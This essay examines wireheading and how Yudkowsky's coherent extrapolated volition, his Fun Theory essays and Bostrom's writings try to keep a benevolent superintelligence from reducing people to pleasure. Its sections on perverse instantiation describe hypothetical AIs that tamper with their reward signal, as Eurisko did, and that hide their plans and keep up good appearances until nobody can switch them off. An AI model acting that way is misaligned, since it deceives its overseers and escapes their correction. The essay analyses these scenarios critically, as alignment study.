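# How visions of benevolent superintelligence try to avoid reducing people to pleasure

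## What wireheading is and why a well-meaning AI might cause it

Wireheading means giving people lasting pleasure by acting directly on their brains, so that how they feel no longer depends on what they do or what happens to them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) usually introduce it with a simple case. Engineers build a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person at planning, science and engineering, and tell it to make people happy. The machine could cure diseases or find people better work, but this would raise happiness only somewhat, because healthy people with good jobs still get bored and lose friends. An electrode in the right part of the brain would raise happiness further and keep it there. The machine therefore fits one to everybody, because electrodes do best on the measure the engineers chose.

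Nobody in this scenario wishes anyone harm, but most people who write about it consider the outcome a disaster. Some of them have tried to work out what a benevolent superintelligence would have to be like to avoid it. A minority thinks it would be good to give people permanent bliss.

### Where the idea and the word come from

The idea of wireheading comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds was sending quarter-second bursts of current into a rat's brain as it moved about an open space, and he noticed that it kept going back to the place where it had received the last shock. Later tests used a chamber where a rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a pedal, and Olds and Milner (1954) published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of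 septal area and other regions*. When the pedal did nothing, a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When the pedal delivered current, a rat pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour.

Rats will pursue this stimulation in preference to food and water, according to the review *Dopamine and Beyond*. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy (2014) adds that the rats cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, lose interest in sex and sleep, and die early, though his account of the deaths is second-hand. These observations show how hard a rat will work for the current, which may differ from how much the rat enjoys it.

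The word came later, from fiction. In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969 under another title, a detective finds a friend dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his head. The friend apparently starved while running current through the pleasure centre of his brain. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky credits Niven with the term in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length study of how to build a benevolent machine.

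### Two senses of the word

In the same glossary entry, Yudkowsky also uses the word in a second sense, for an AI that pursues an indicator of success instead of success itself. The stock example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko could change its own rules, and it rated each rule by how often the rule had contributed to a good result. As Yampolskiy recounts, a rule appeared that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, and it soon had a very high rating. This example doesn't involve a brain, and there is no reason to think Eurisko felt pleasure.

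Below, "wireheading" on its own always has the human sense. The other failure is described in full as an AI tampering with its own reward signal.

An AI wireheading people and an AI wireheading itself can overlap, which is part of why the two are confused. Yampolskiy describes a machine that is rewarded for making humanity happy and discovers that it can alter people to be perfectly content with the universe as it is, instead of doing the difficult work of improving it. That machine wireheads people to increase its own reward. But a machine that controlled its reward directly would no longer need people to be happy, or need people at all.

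### An instruction carried out in a way nobody meant

In the best-known treatment of the happiness case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can pursue this goal only in roughly the ways the sponsor had in mind. It answers questions helpfully, has a delightful personality and makes money, and it gets better at these things as it grows more capable. Then it becomes intelligent enough to work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It goes ahead if it is already too powerful to stop, and otherwise it may conceal the plan until it is. Tests during the earlier period would have shown a machine that behaved well and kept improving.

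Bostrom calls the underlying fault perverse instantiation. The machine achieves its stated goal by a method that the people who set the goal would have rejected. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, explains how even careful programmers can miss this fault. People habitually overlook most ways of reaching a goal without ever considering them, and a machine may lack that habit. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If the programmers then forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

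The goal "Make us happy" has the same problem. Bostrom first illustrates it with electrodes implanted in people's brains, which he considers rather inefficient. A more thorough machine would copy people's minds onto computers, give the copies the digital equivalent of a drug, record one minute of the resulting ecstasy and replay it continuously on fast hardware. If the copies still count as "us", this would produce much more pleasure than electrodes in biological brains.

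Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence may understand that nobody meant this. But its goal came from what the programmers wrote, and knowing what they meant would only help it pursue that goal, for instance by letting it keep up the right appearances until nobody can switch it off. The intended meaning therefore has to be in the goal from the start, and Bostrom thought it very hard to put there. No programming language has a built-in term for happiness. A philosopher's definition, such as his example "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", only replaces one human concept with several others, and somebody would still have to write it in terms of mathematical operators and addresses in a computer's memory. Bostrom was writing in 2014 about goals in hand-written code. AI systems that learn from human text now pick up a detailed concept of happiness without anyone defining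 it. This makes the goal easier to express, but it does not guarantee that training will make the system act on that concept.

Two years before Bostrom's book, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) illustrated the problem in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* with a story about a genie. The genie says it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles, and enforce them throughout the universe forever. It is dangerous because it can use methods no human would expect and takes its instructions literally, without the common sense people bring to each other's requests. What it does to the universe depends on the principles it receives, particularly what they count as good for a person.

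### Three theories of what makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort the answers to that question into three families.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person and only suffering is bad. *The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page from God and the Good Life, quotes the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham calling pleasure "the only good" and pain "without exception, the only evil". A machine with hedonism as its goal would first need to identify pleasure in the brain. Muehlhauser and Helm start from neuroscience according to which pleasure is a gloss that certain brain regions add to sensations, not a sensation itself. The machine could apply this gloss at full strength to everything a person senses. Or it could rebuild the brain to add all of the gloss to one dependable, easily produced experience, such as lying motionless on the ground.

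Desire theory holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that their desires are actually fulfilled. Someone who wanted a faithful spouse and wrongly believes they have one has not got what they wanted. This seems to rule out the electrode for anyone who does not want it. But Muehlhauser and Helm point out that a machine could change people's desires by changing their brains. Desires conflict within one person and between people, so no world could satisfy them all, and it might be easier to rewire everyone to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Idealized versions of the theory count only the desires a person would have if better informed, and Muehlhauser and Helm recommend theories of this type as the most promising to give a machine.

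Objective-list theory holds that several things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. The list usually includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, and often pleasure. A wireheaded person would have pleasure in full but could lack everything else on the list, and under this theory their contentment would not make up for the loss.

### Hedonium and the experience machine

If a machine put an electrode in every person's head, people would at least still exist. But a machine built to maximize pleasure wherever it occurs would have no particular need for human beings. Muehlhauser and Helm write that a superintelligence with this goal would gather all available resources and fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each running the best possible experience in a loop.

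Bostrom uses the word hedonium for matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else, and he describes how a machine might make it with fewer resources. The machine would leave out every faculty that pleasure does not require, possibly including memory, perception, language and the ability to plan. It would simulate the rest coarsely and look up the results of repeated calculations in a table, and it might let many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut has to satisfy only the machine's own definition of pleasure, so if that definition is slightly wrong, the hedonium might not feel anything.

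In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a different device, an experience machine that gives a person any experiences they like. Neuropsychologists stimulate the brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book while floating in a tank with electrodes attached. Once inside, the person does not know about the tank. Nozick used the machine to test hedonism and similar views. If nothing matters to a person except how life feels from the inside, they should have no reason to refuse the machine.

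Nozick's experience machine differs from wireheading in a way that affects the arguments, though discussions of AI often treat them as the same thing. The machine supplies a rich but false life. Its user seems to write a novel and make a friend, and the natural complaint is that neither is real. Wireheading supplies pleasure without content. A wireheaded person need not have any false beliefs, so the complaint has to be that their life lacks something. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, describes a version of Nozick's device that is really a wireheading machine, since it gives the user maximal pleasure without even imaginary novels or friends. The pleasure lasts for the rest of an abnormally long life, and the scientists fire user and machine into deep space at close to the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere.

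The line between wireheading and Nozick's experience machine is somewhat blurred. One reader of Muehlhauser's essay objected that pleasure without variety would fall short of the maximum, so a device that delivered maximum pleasure would have to generate a whole world, which would make it an experience machine again. Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a machine that adds full pleasure to every sensation, and compare it to the experience machine. Its users would still see and hear things, but a funeral would feel as good as a wedding. Since nothing that happened to them could change how they felt, the case belongs with wireheading.

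### The main texts and two kinds of safeguard

Most of the thinking about how to prevent this outcome is in three works. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is a design proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. His Fun Theory sequence (2008–2009) is a series of essays on what would make life worth living in a world without scarcity, and it ends with advice to writers who want to set stories in such a world. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is a philosophical book about what people would have left to live for in a "solved world", where technology can do every practical task better than they can. AI companies have since published their own, mostly shorter, accounts of a good future.

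The safeguards in these works are of two types. A procedural safeguard is a rule about how the AI decides or how much it may intervene. *Creating Friendly AI* contains an early example. Yudkowsky considers a system whose highest goal is to arrive at goals that satisfy people as much as possible. Such a system can succeed simply by modifying people's brains until they are satisfied. He proposes making that aim no longer the highest. It may still help the AI work out its goals, but it cannot override the goals the AI already has, including that people must consent to what is done to them. The AI therefore rejects the idea of altering its programmer's brain without permission. The rule does not count against permanent pleasure itself, and it would not protect a person who asked for it.

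A substantive safeguard is a statement of what a good life must contain. If the statement includes friendship with real people, an AI that follows it cannot leave everyone alone with an electrode, even if they agree to it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* relies mainly on procedural safeguards, including limits on when the AI may act on its predictions of what people would want. The Fun Theory essays and *Deep Utopia* are mostly about what a good life contains.

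## How coherent extrapolated volition holds pleasure back

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), programmers would build a procedure for working out what humanity would want under better conditions, and the AI would act on the result instead of a goal that somebody wrote down, like that of the machine with the electrodes. Pleasure would count only as much as people would want it to after thinking it over. How well this protects anyone from permanent bliss depends on the details of the procedure and on which of them the AI has to follow.

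### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains it. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses that it is in box A, so his decision is to take box A. Yudkowsky says that in another sense Fred wants box B, and calls this Fred's volition. A friend who knows where the diamond is and still gives Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

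Fred picks box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong in four ways: Fred is disappointed when he opens the box; he will later wish he had chosen differently; he wanted the box with the diamond and picked A only because he thought that was the one; and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. The choice of description hardly matters with diamonds, but it matters a lot with wireheading. A machine could prevent both the disappointment and the regret by giving Fred the empty box and stimulating his brain until he loved it. The last two descriptions rule this out because they are about what Fred wanted before anyone touched his brain.

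CEV follows the last description. The AI models a version of Fred who knows what the AI knows, and looks at what that version chooses. Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for the procedure that leads from the real Fred to his volition. The initial dynamic is the first one the AI runs, and it may later replace itself with something people would like better.

Coherent extrapolated volition has to start from people as they are now. Yudkowsky compares it to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. He also rules out circular questions, such as how a person would define some quality if they already had more of it. A wireheaded person would presumably approve of wireheading, but under this rule that approval alone doesn't count. The present person would have to reach the same view by learning and thinking.

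Yudkowsky later restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment. There he explains why the AI should not simply predict what people will believe in a thousand years and act on that now. The AI's own behaviour would influence what people came to believe. Even if it did nothing, people might by then have "accidentally blissed themselves out" while modifying their own brains, and the AI would treat their opinions as the latest in moral progress. To avoid this, Yudkowsky needs a test for which changes of mind are improvements, and he suggests counting those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

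### What each clause does to a wish for bliss

Four main clauses in the definition of CEV describe the improved people whose wishes the AI should follow. Yudkowsky does not apply these clauses to a wish for permanent pleasure, but an invented case shows fairly clearly how they would work. Suppose Ann asks the AI for an implant that will keep her in bliss for the rest of her life.

The "knew more" clause gets Fred his diamond. Ann may believe that she will still care for her daughter after she gets the implant. If she would in fact lose interest in everybody, and would withdraw her request if she knew this, then her volition is against the implant. The clause can also favour an implant. Ann's neighbour refuses one because he expects the pleasure to wear off within a month, but he might want one if he learned that the pleasure would last.

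To illustrate "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who with another week of thought would find a simple way using three ropes and a teddy bear. He also includes thinking better in the phrase. If Ann wants the implant because she is lonely, more thought might lead her to a better remedy for loneliness, but if she wants bliss for its own sake, her plan may contain no mistake for her to find.

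The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve. Fred says somebody has to stop Steve from hurting people, but his real reason is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

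The clause about being "more the people we wished we were" probably does the most to hold bliss back, since Ann may want the implant the way a smoker wants a cigarette, while wishing she didn't. A further clause strengthens this effect by counting only the desires people would want counted. The AI determines which those are before it works out anything else, so Ann could have a craving excluded from the start. But a man whose ideal is to be free of all striving would move closer to bliss by becoming more the person he wished he were. The Arbital entry mentions greater self-control as part of this clause, and notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others. Ann might answer that question differently depending on whether she was guided by her tiredness or her ambition.

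"Had grown up farther together" means that the AI has to estimate how people would influence each other over the years, rather than extrapolate the person Ann would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. These influences include the social pressures that make people kinder, and Ann's daughter would get to argue with her. Yudkowsky allows that people may want to leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. They might feel the same about a brilliant advertising campaign for implants. But a taste for bliss could also spread through honest conversation.

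These clauses should filter out a wish for bliss that rests on a factual mistake, a bad plan, an unwanted craving or isolation. They would keep a wish that rests on none of these, and philosophers disagree about how many people would have one.

### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far to trust a prediction about what people want. He expected to replace them with something more elegant.

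Distance is how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps were that led to it. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need a long education and a lot of argument, after which the answer would seem obvious. At long distance, the volition makes no sense to them. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance, while the Fred who gives up on murder is at medium distance. Ann's discovery that the implant would end her interest in her daughter is also at short distance. An Ann who concluded after several centuries of reflection that only pleasure matters would be much farther away.

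Spread is how unpredictable the volition is. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate. If Ann would end up wanting the implant in half of the ways her thinking might go, her volition has a lot of spread, so the AI should leave her options open and wait for her to decide. LessWrong quotes a similar remark by Yudkowsky that when people's wishes could turn out in several different ways, the AI should keep acceptable options open and "not try to decide itself".

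A person's volition is muddled when it contradicts itself. Yudkowsky's example is someone who would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. Ann's volition is muddled if she would regret having the implant but would also resent not having it.

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. People who are horrified by universal bliss could therefore outweigh a larger number who are mildly curious about it. But hedonists with a settled philosophy would also have more influence than their numbers alone would give them. Yudkowsky says coherence should be easier to counter than to create, so if humanity were divided, the AI would tend not to act.

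### Predicted wishes can veto more easily than they can command

The strongest safeguard against imposing bliss on people is that a "no" counts for more than a "yes". In the paper's first version of the rules, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A "yes" also loses weight faster than a "no" as distance, spread and muddle increase.

Yudkowsky uses cheesecake to explain why a warning from humanity's distant future selves should carry more weight than a command. Suppose there is an 80% probability that these unimaginably distant selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but he thinks it probably is a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. The distant selves may know something, and heeding their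 warning requires little of people, while obeying a command could remake everybody's life on grounds that nobody alive can check.

How much agreement the AI needs also depends on how specific the goal is. It needs more consensus to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than into a broad one, and less to steer humanity away from a narrow range. Permanent bliss for everyone is a very narrow range because it puts every person in the same condition and keeps them there. The AI would therefore need overwhelming agreement to bring it about, but relatively little to avoid it.

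The cheesecake rule can also restrict volunteers. An AI that stops people from destroying cheesecakes is restraining living people on behalf of selves they do not understand. It might likewise refuse Ann her implant, or stop her from building one, because of an objection she cannot follow. Yudkowsky would not let one human do this to another. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, because people are bad at guessing each other's volitions and too fond of meddling. But he thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. In his view, it would not help Fred to have a genie that explained why a wish was dangerous and then granted it anyway.

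### Emergency aid and background rules

Two other provisions limit how far the AI would act on the wishes it is sure of. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to satisfice, which means choosing an option that is good enough, whereas the machine with the electrodes looks for the best possible one. He also guesses that they would want it to give "emergency first aid to human civilization" without doing humanity's work for it. Such an AI might treat Ann's depression and leave the rest of her life to her.

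First aid also requires less exact predictions. The AI would look for measures acceptable across the range of things people might turn out to want, and Yudkowsky expects the most agreement where the need is most obvious. He sees the arrangement as a breathing space in which humanity can grow up. Once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions, they can simply vote. Permanent bliss would make growing up pointless or impossible. But satisficing is only Yudkowsky's guess about what people would want, and he has no separate rule to stop the AI from maximizing something if their volitions favoured it.

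The second limit is on the kind of change the AI makes. Yudkowsky would like it to choose universal background rules, few enough for anyone to learn, instead of optimizing the details of each life. These would be something like laws of nature, and the existing one he most wants to replace is that people age, weaken and die. People should be able to use the rules to understand, predict and manipulate their world. Such an AI would not adjust Ann's mood from day to day. A short list of rules could still impose bliss, since "everyone always feels wonderful" is a single short rule. The better protection is the requirement that people be able to act on their world, since that ability would mean little to someone absorbed in an implant.

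### Shutdown and the Last Judge

If people's volitions turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI must not guess. It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or suspends itself, or shuts down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent and says programmers should not force an answer. This matters for wireheading because CEV does not fall back on pleasure when extrapolation fails. A designer could be tempted to add that fallback, since people who cannot agree on a good life might still agree that pleasure is pleasant.

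A person, whom Yudkowsky calls the Last Judge, might also check the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it. The judge can approve the outcome or stop it, but cannot ask for changes. If the judge stops it, the programmers may try another plausible definition of what humanity wants. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, because with more they would in effect be picking the future they liked best.

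A judge who saw billions of people lying still and smiling would presumably stop the AI. But Yudkowsky thinks that any future, even a very good one, will contain something horrifying to people today. If Americans of 1800 had seen the America of 2000, he thinks, even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. So he wants a tolerant and broad-minded judge, who won't stop the future just because it is strange. Such a judge might also decide that a world of bliss only looks bad to someone from a more primitive age. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether there would be a judge at all, writing only that a finished theory of safe AI might require one.

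On Arbital he adds practical difficulties. The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only the answer. The predicted future might contain material that would damage the mind of anyone who looked at it. If nobody looks, an unforeseen fault in the procedure could go unnoticed until it was too late.

### A worked example

Suppose the AI considers a proposal to give everyone permanent bliss. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing volitions, so the numbers here are illustrative. A "yes" counts in full at short distance, half at medium distance and a tenth at long distance. A "no" counts in full, nine tenths and half at the same distances. The AI changes everybody's brain only if the score in favour reaches 50, and a score of 20 against vetoes the change.

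| Distance | For bliss | Against bliss | Score for | Score against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15% | 60% | 15 | 60 |
| Medium | 40% | 30% | 20 | 27 |
| Long | 80% | 8% | 8 | 4 |

The remaining people at each distance are unpredictable. In all three cases, the AI leaves people as they are. At short distance, the proposal loses. At medium distance, more people want bliss than oppose it, but their wishes lose force faster than the objections, and the 30% who object have enough weight to veto it. At long distance, hardly anyone objects, so there is no veto, but the support of 80% of humanity shrinks to a score of 8.

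If the long-distance figures were reversed, with 80% against bliss and 8% for it, the score against would be 40, and the AI would rule the proposal out. A distant majority of that size is therefore enough to prevent bliss but not to impose it, as with the cheesecake.

Now suppose a short explanation is enough to convince most people, so that 90% favour bliss at short distance and 3% oppose it, and that no strong objection appears farther out. The score in favour is 90, so the AI can go ahead. With these weights, the AI could put people in bliss because of a clear and widely shared wish, but not because of an eccentric conclusion reached by distant selves.

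### Why nothing in the first step forbids wireheading

Partway through the paper, Yudkowsky changes his mind about how much of this to build in. He writes that he had been confusing CEV as an initial dynamic, which only has to find out what people want, with CEV as "a Nice Place To Live", a world that people might choose to live in under such an AI. The small set of background rules belongs to the second, and he decides that the rules on coherence and influence do too, including the asymmetry between vetoes and commands. He calls these features auxiliary dynamics, which the programmers should normally leave out and people's volitions can add later.

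His main reason is that a cautious procedure is hard to improve. If every change requires a broad compromise, so does changing that rule, and humanity could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore thinks a sufficiently strong win might need to be able to rewrite the initial dynamic completely. The auxiliary rules would also add complexity and chances of error, and they are hard to remove.

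Without the discounts, bliss wins the bottom row of the table by 80 to 8. If the initial dynamic counted that as strong enough, it could write a successor that aimed for bliss and did not satisfice. Yudkowsky allows that the old rules might still appear in the initial dynamic if they did not create too much inertia, and elsewhere he says he would not object to a first step that respected vetoes from long distance. But the worked example depended on these rules, which are now optional.

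Yudkowsky also rejects biasing the procedure toward positive emotions, for instance by extrapolating people's compassion and leaving out their hatred. He argues that the judgement that compassion is better than hatred also comes from people, so the procedure should extrapolate that judgement instead of taking the programmers' word for it. He was not talking about pleasure here, but his argument implies that the programmers should not tell the AI that pleasure is good or that a life of nothing but pleasure is bad.

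The other proposal is a bill of rights, which could protect people from forced wireheading by including a right not to have one's brain altered without permission. A correspondent worried that without such rights, 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or make sure that they grew up to be just as selfish. Yudkowsky had already called this "a real possibility". A majority that favoured bliss could presumably do the same to people who refused it. He still would not write the rights in, because he argues that the AI can only learn from people which rights are inalienable. If most people's volitions did not recognize a right, he argues, putting it in anyway would mean taking over the world. He expects the successor to the initial dynamic to have a bill of rights, but thinks that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

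Yudkowsky considers an AI that grants each individual their own extrapolated wish, which would at least leave unwilling people alone. He rejects it as a first step because people could move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but not back. Separate wishes would also produce strange results for infants, who do not yet want to become adults. *Creating Friendly AI* had relied on consent, but by 2004 Yudkowsky said he was no longer sure about banning every nonconsensual effect, a view he had once held.

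In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, objects that Yudkowsky did not properly take humanity's consent into account. The host, Liron Shapira, thinks CEV already includes it. As described in 2004, CEV includes a prediction of what people would agree to, and perhaps a judge, but nobody asks Ann before the AI acts. If the AI predicts that she would come to approve of the implant, her refusal today counts as one piece of evidence among others.

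### Why Yudkowsky left the content open

His reasons are partly about fairness. He writes that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a larger vote than anyone else. If terrorists were building a superintelligence and sincerely did not want to ruin the future, he would advise them not to write in their own values. They would give him the same advice, so he should follow it too. On Arbital, the example is the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed an AI to give everyone a glorious death in battle.

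The other reason, which has more to do with pleasure, is that Yudkowsky thinks any list of principles would be too short. In the 2004 paper he pictures human values as a sum of hundreds of components, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. If programmers copied only the first ten into an AI, it would disregard U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. He mentions the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* and Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from pain but disregard their liberty. Wireheading is an extreme case of the same failure, in which the list has only one item. On Arbital he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that are good in themselves, which includes "pleasures and satisfactions" along with life, health and some two dozen others. Yudkowsky says that even this list is certainly incomplete.

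An AI that looks at everything people care about will find friendship, curiosity, fairness and mischief, and a pleasure implant does nothing for any of them. This is the best reason in Yudkowsky's writing to expect that CEV would not reduce people to bliss. But the argument works only if people would still want to keep those drives after learning and thinking a great deal. A person could decide that they would rather be rid of curiosity than satisfy it, and CEV would respect that decision too.

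### What Yudkowsky has said since

The restatement on Arbital keeps the basic design but puts more weight on coherence. The AI acts only where nearly everyone's volitions agree. In Yudkowsky's example, people agree that they don't want a runaway machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should deal with the machine and leave the toppings to them. If people were divided over bliss in the same way, the AI would presumably leave that choice to them too, and Ann might get her implant while her neighbour went without. Yudkowsky has also become less willing to accept that humanity wants nothing coherent, and would suspect a flaw in the procedure if it found no agreement anywhere.

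In the same entry, Yudkowsky considers a person who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He suggests that one reasonable way to help would be to measure how happy each pizza would make them and offer the one they would enjoy most. But giving a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best would not be helpful. So pleasure can settle a choice that a person's other preferences leave open, but it doesn't override a commitment they have made.

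He also adds a check in case most people are "selfish bastards". The AI would separately extrapolate the volition of the people who contributed to the project, and that volition would get a yes-or-no vote on the plan for everyone. If the vote was no, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard others if given unchecked power. A plan for universal bliss might well fail the vote. The second attempt would help less, because it targets selfishness, and a person who wants bliss for all of humanity may sincerely care about everyone's welfare.

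A bargaining scheme that Yudkowsky takes from Bostrom also gives minorities some protection, by letting people concentrate their influence on the questions they care about most. In 2023 he added a note conceding a serious flaw that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. In the original scheme, if bargaining fails, one participant chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The others then face a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 100, for an expected value slightly below zero, and they would give up almost the whole future to avoid the draw. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random draw as the fallback. So a minority that dreads bliss can rely on the strength of its feelings only if somebody has chosen a safer fallback.

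In the same note he wrote that CEV "probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans to try implementing anyways". The rest of the entry is also clear that the first superhuman AI should do some limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, rather than implement CEV. People could agree in advance to pursue CEV with a later AI.

Yudkowsky returned to CEV more recently in *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. They call CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values a superintelligence should follow, and they still recommend extrapolating the volition of all living humans. They write that the AI need only solve enough of the problems in human life to avoid a catastrophically bad result. They also consider the whole subject a distraction for now, since nobody can reliably give an AI any particular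 goal.

In *Losing the Future*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that galaxies full of tiny, blissful minds would probably be a tragedy compared with what the future could have been. They expect that people, given the choice, would want "complicated happiness bound to the events of our lives, not a drugged-out stupor". If that prediction is wrong, the initial dynamic has no rule to prevent the stupor.

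## What Fun Theory requires of a good life

In his Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky explains why he expects people to refuse the stupor. He builds on his earlier argument that people have good reason to want things other than happiness.

### The discovery pill

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls meeting the futurist Greg Stock, who expected that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him he wouldn't take one. Stock answered that the pill would be so much more fun that doing actual science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would therefore make sure never to take one.

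Someone who thinks like Stock could object that Yudkowsky presumably does science because discovering things feels wonderful, so he is confused to refuse a better supply of the same feeling. Yudkowsky replies by distinguishing what an action causes from why a person does it. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, he is glad to be rid of the pain, but he may care more about being able to finish the post. Joy might likewise come with every discovery without being the only reason to make one. To prove that all value comes down to happiness, a philosopher would have to show that happiness is the only result that ever counts, not just that it is always among the results or even always the most important. Yudkowsky adds that if people acted only for their own happiness, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anybody else's.

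Yudkowsky places no value on things that nobody experiences, such as a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room. He thinks a discovery has its full value only if somebody has actually made it and also enjoys it, and a pill can supply only the enjoyment.

Yudkowsky's objection to the pill still applies if he would forget about it and stop minding once he had taken it, because he is choosing which future to bring about. He considers a holodeck, a room that simulates a whole world, in which people fall in love with characters who have no minds. He would refuse to go in even if he could take another pill to forget where he was, because in that future he would be in love with nobody, whatever he believed at the time.

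This argument shows that refusing the pill isn't confused. People often want something to be true, not just to believe it, as parents want their children to be safe. But the argument doesn't show that everyone feels this way about discovery, or that Stock would be wrong to take the pill. One commenter on the essay objected that if Yudkowsky values discovery for itself, valuing it must make him happy. The commenter admitted that happiness then becomes the final reason for everything "by definition, not by evidence". If "happiness" is used that broadly, it also covers the satisfaction of refusing the pill, so the objection gives Yudkowsky no reason to take it.

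### Why losing boredom could be enough

Yudkowsky ends the essay with a list of things he values for their own sake, including art, love, freedom and friendship. He had already argued in the 2004 paper on CEV that any such list would be too short. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) he goes further, claiming that a future missing just one item could lose most of its worth. He thinks sympathy, boredom and consciousness each matter this much. He made the general case later the same month in *Value is Fragile*.

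Boredom is probably the most important of the three for wireheading. Yudkowsky uses the word to mean a dislike of repeating things that no longer teach a person anything. People don't need to get bored with low-level processes that support everything else, such as breathing, or with very general ones, such as thinking, but they should look for novelty in between. Playing the same level of *Super Mario Brothers* forever falls in this middle range, and changing the colour of the pixels each time would not make it new.

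An example with invented numbers shows how much this one value matters. Suppose an AI scores every hour of a person's life for everything else people care about, including friendship and discovery. The best possible hour scores 10, and an ordinary good hour scores 6. If repeating an hour doesn't lower its score, a thousand repeats of the best hour are worth 10,000 points and a thousand different good hours only 6,000, so the AI puts the person in a loop. If each repeat is instead worth half as much as the one before, the loop is worth less than 20 points, however long it runs. An AI that accounts for everything except repetition can therefore still produce something close to the minute of ecstasy that Bostrom's machine replays.

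Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent being would not necessarily get bored, even though trying new things is useful. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better ways to make them, but spend less effort on the search as it found fewer improvements. It would then use the best method over and over. People may have evolved boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but they now want novelty for its own sake, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control. He imagines aliens who never evolved this desire. They might all endlessly replay the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while machines without consciousness looked for a better game. Or they might turn themselves into "orgasmium", his word for what Bostrom calls hedonium.

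### Challenge, novelty and consequences

Yudkowsky condensed the series into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his advice to authors. He isn't hostile to pleasure. He complains that an unskilled torturer can cause more pain in thirty seconds than a highly skilled lover can cause pleasure in thirty minutes, and he would like this imbalance corrected. But several of the laws together rule out the main ways that a wish for happiness could lead to stimulating people's brains with electrodes.

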